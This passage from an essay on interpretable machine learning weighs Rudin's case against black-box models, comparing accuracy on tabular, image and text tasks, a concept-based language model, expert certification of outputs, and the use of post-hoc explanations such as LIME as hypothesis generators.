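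This comparison supports interpretable models less than it seems to. As Rudin herself says, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and it would probably be interpretable if its owners published it. The example shows that a short public rule can match a secret one. To find out whether interpretable models can match complicated ones, we need to compare the two directly.

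### Accuracy on tables, images and text

Rudin expected little difference in accuracy when the data form a table of meaningful features, such as a credit file. The strongest readable competitor is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up values from a learned curve for each feature and a learned surface for some pairs of features. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) supports her. It compares models on 40 datasets by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM averaged 0.919, and LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, each averaged 0.917. The EBM's small lead came from 16 synthetic datasets, and the three were almost level on the 24 real ones. More compact rule-based models were up to 1.4 points behind.

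A larger comparison is less encouraging. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 results of TabArena, a benchmark of 99 methods on 51 datasets. The methods are rated like chess players, so a 400-point lead means winning about 91 per cent of the time.

| Model | Can people read it? | Rating | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 34% |
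| EBM | Partly | 1,254 | 21% |
| LightGBM | No | 1,410 | 17% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4% |

By these ratings, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71 per cent of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on about 98 per cent. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. Such models have changed the rankings quickly. In the original benchmark paper, *TabArena* (2025), a neural network called RealMLP came first, just 37 points ahead of LightGBM, but by October 2026 it was in 21st place. Rudin's proposed rule applies only where an interpretable model is equally accurate, so it would now cover fewer tasks than when she proposed it.

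Averages hide large differences between tasks. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost's F1 score on three of seven datasets, but was at least 0.4 behind on three others. Rudin also argues that people improve the data once they can see what a model is doing, a benefit that benchmarks don't measure because their data is fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1 per cent, while interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and led to significant improvements.

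The EBM is also harder to read than its reputation suggests. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that its surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a simple bell shape. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as those that use only single-feature curves and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces. Someone who instead smooths an EBM's curves afterwards to make them presentable is again explaining the model with an approximation. Even when people can read a model completely, they can still draw false conclusions about the world from it if it contains a suppressor variable.

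Some interpretable image classifiers compare parts of a picture with typical parts of known examples. *SIDE* (2025) reports that its version keeps high performance even on ImageNet, though training takes several complicated stages. People can see which parts the classifier matched, but a deep network still determines what counts as a match.

Until recently, language models seemed the least likely candidates for this approach. Madsen and colleagues built interpretability into the training of Steerling-8B, the model that learned to handle hidden words. They assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model's score for each possible next token is the exact sum of contributions from these concepts and a remainder they do not cover, much as the lender's score is a sum of points.

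They also trained smaller models with and without the concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Including the concepts reduced performance by the same small amount at every scale, and the larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

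This is good evidence against the assumption that interpretability must require greater sacrifices as models grow. But the exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to output. An ordinary deep network still computes which concepts are present, and nobody can read that part. Steerling-8B is also small by current standards, so a lender or hospital that wanted the most capable language model could not yet get one built this way.

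### Checking outputs instead

Afroogh and colleagues oppose using post-hoc explanations to win users' trust. Like Rudin, they argue that the surrogates used in practice are necessarily unfaithful or, at best, of unknown faithfulness. They propose that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it if it performs well. People could then rely on it, as they rely on many things they don't understand. The proposal still allows inherently interpretable models and the use of explanation tools by developers to find faults.

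Verification works better for a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm than for a loan denial, which nobody can check in the same way. It also can't replace reasons for a person whose file contains an error. Even if the model is excellent and was rightly certified, an applicant whose credit utilization is misreported needs to know that utilization affected the decision in order to look for the mistake.

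There are also some theoretical reasons to doubt that surrogates are faithful. Oh cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is NP-hard or worse. Oh still defends post-hoc methods in science as a source of hypotheses to test.

The same defence applies to claims about the model itself, and it is the best reason to keep using these methods. When LIME suggested that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", an engineer could delete the word and run the classifier again. If LIME had been wrong, the engineer would have lost a few minutes. For this use, the surrogate only has to suggest possibilities worth testing more often than guesswork would, so it need not be accurate everywhere. This use also helps with models already in service and with tasks where Rudin's proposed rule would still allow black boxes because no readable model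 is accurate enough.
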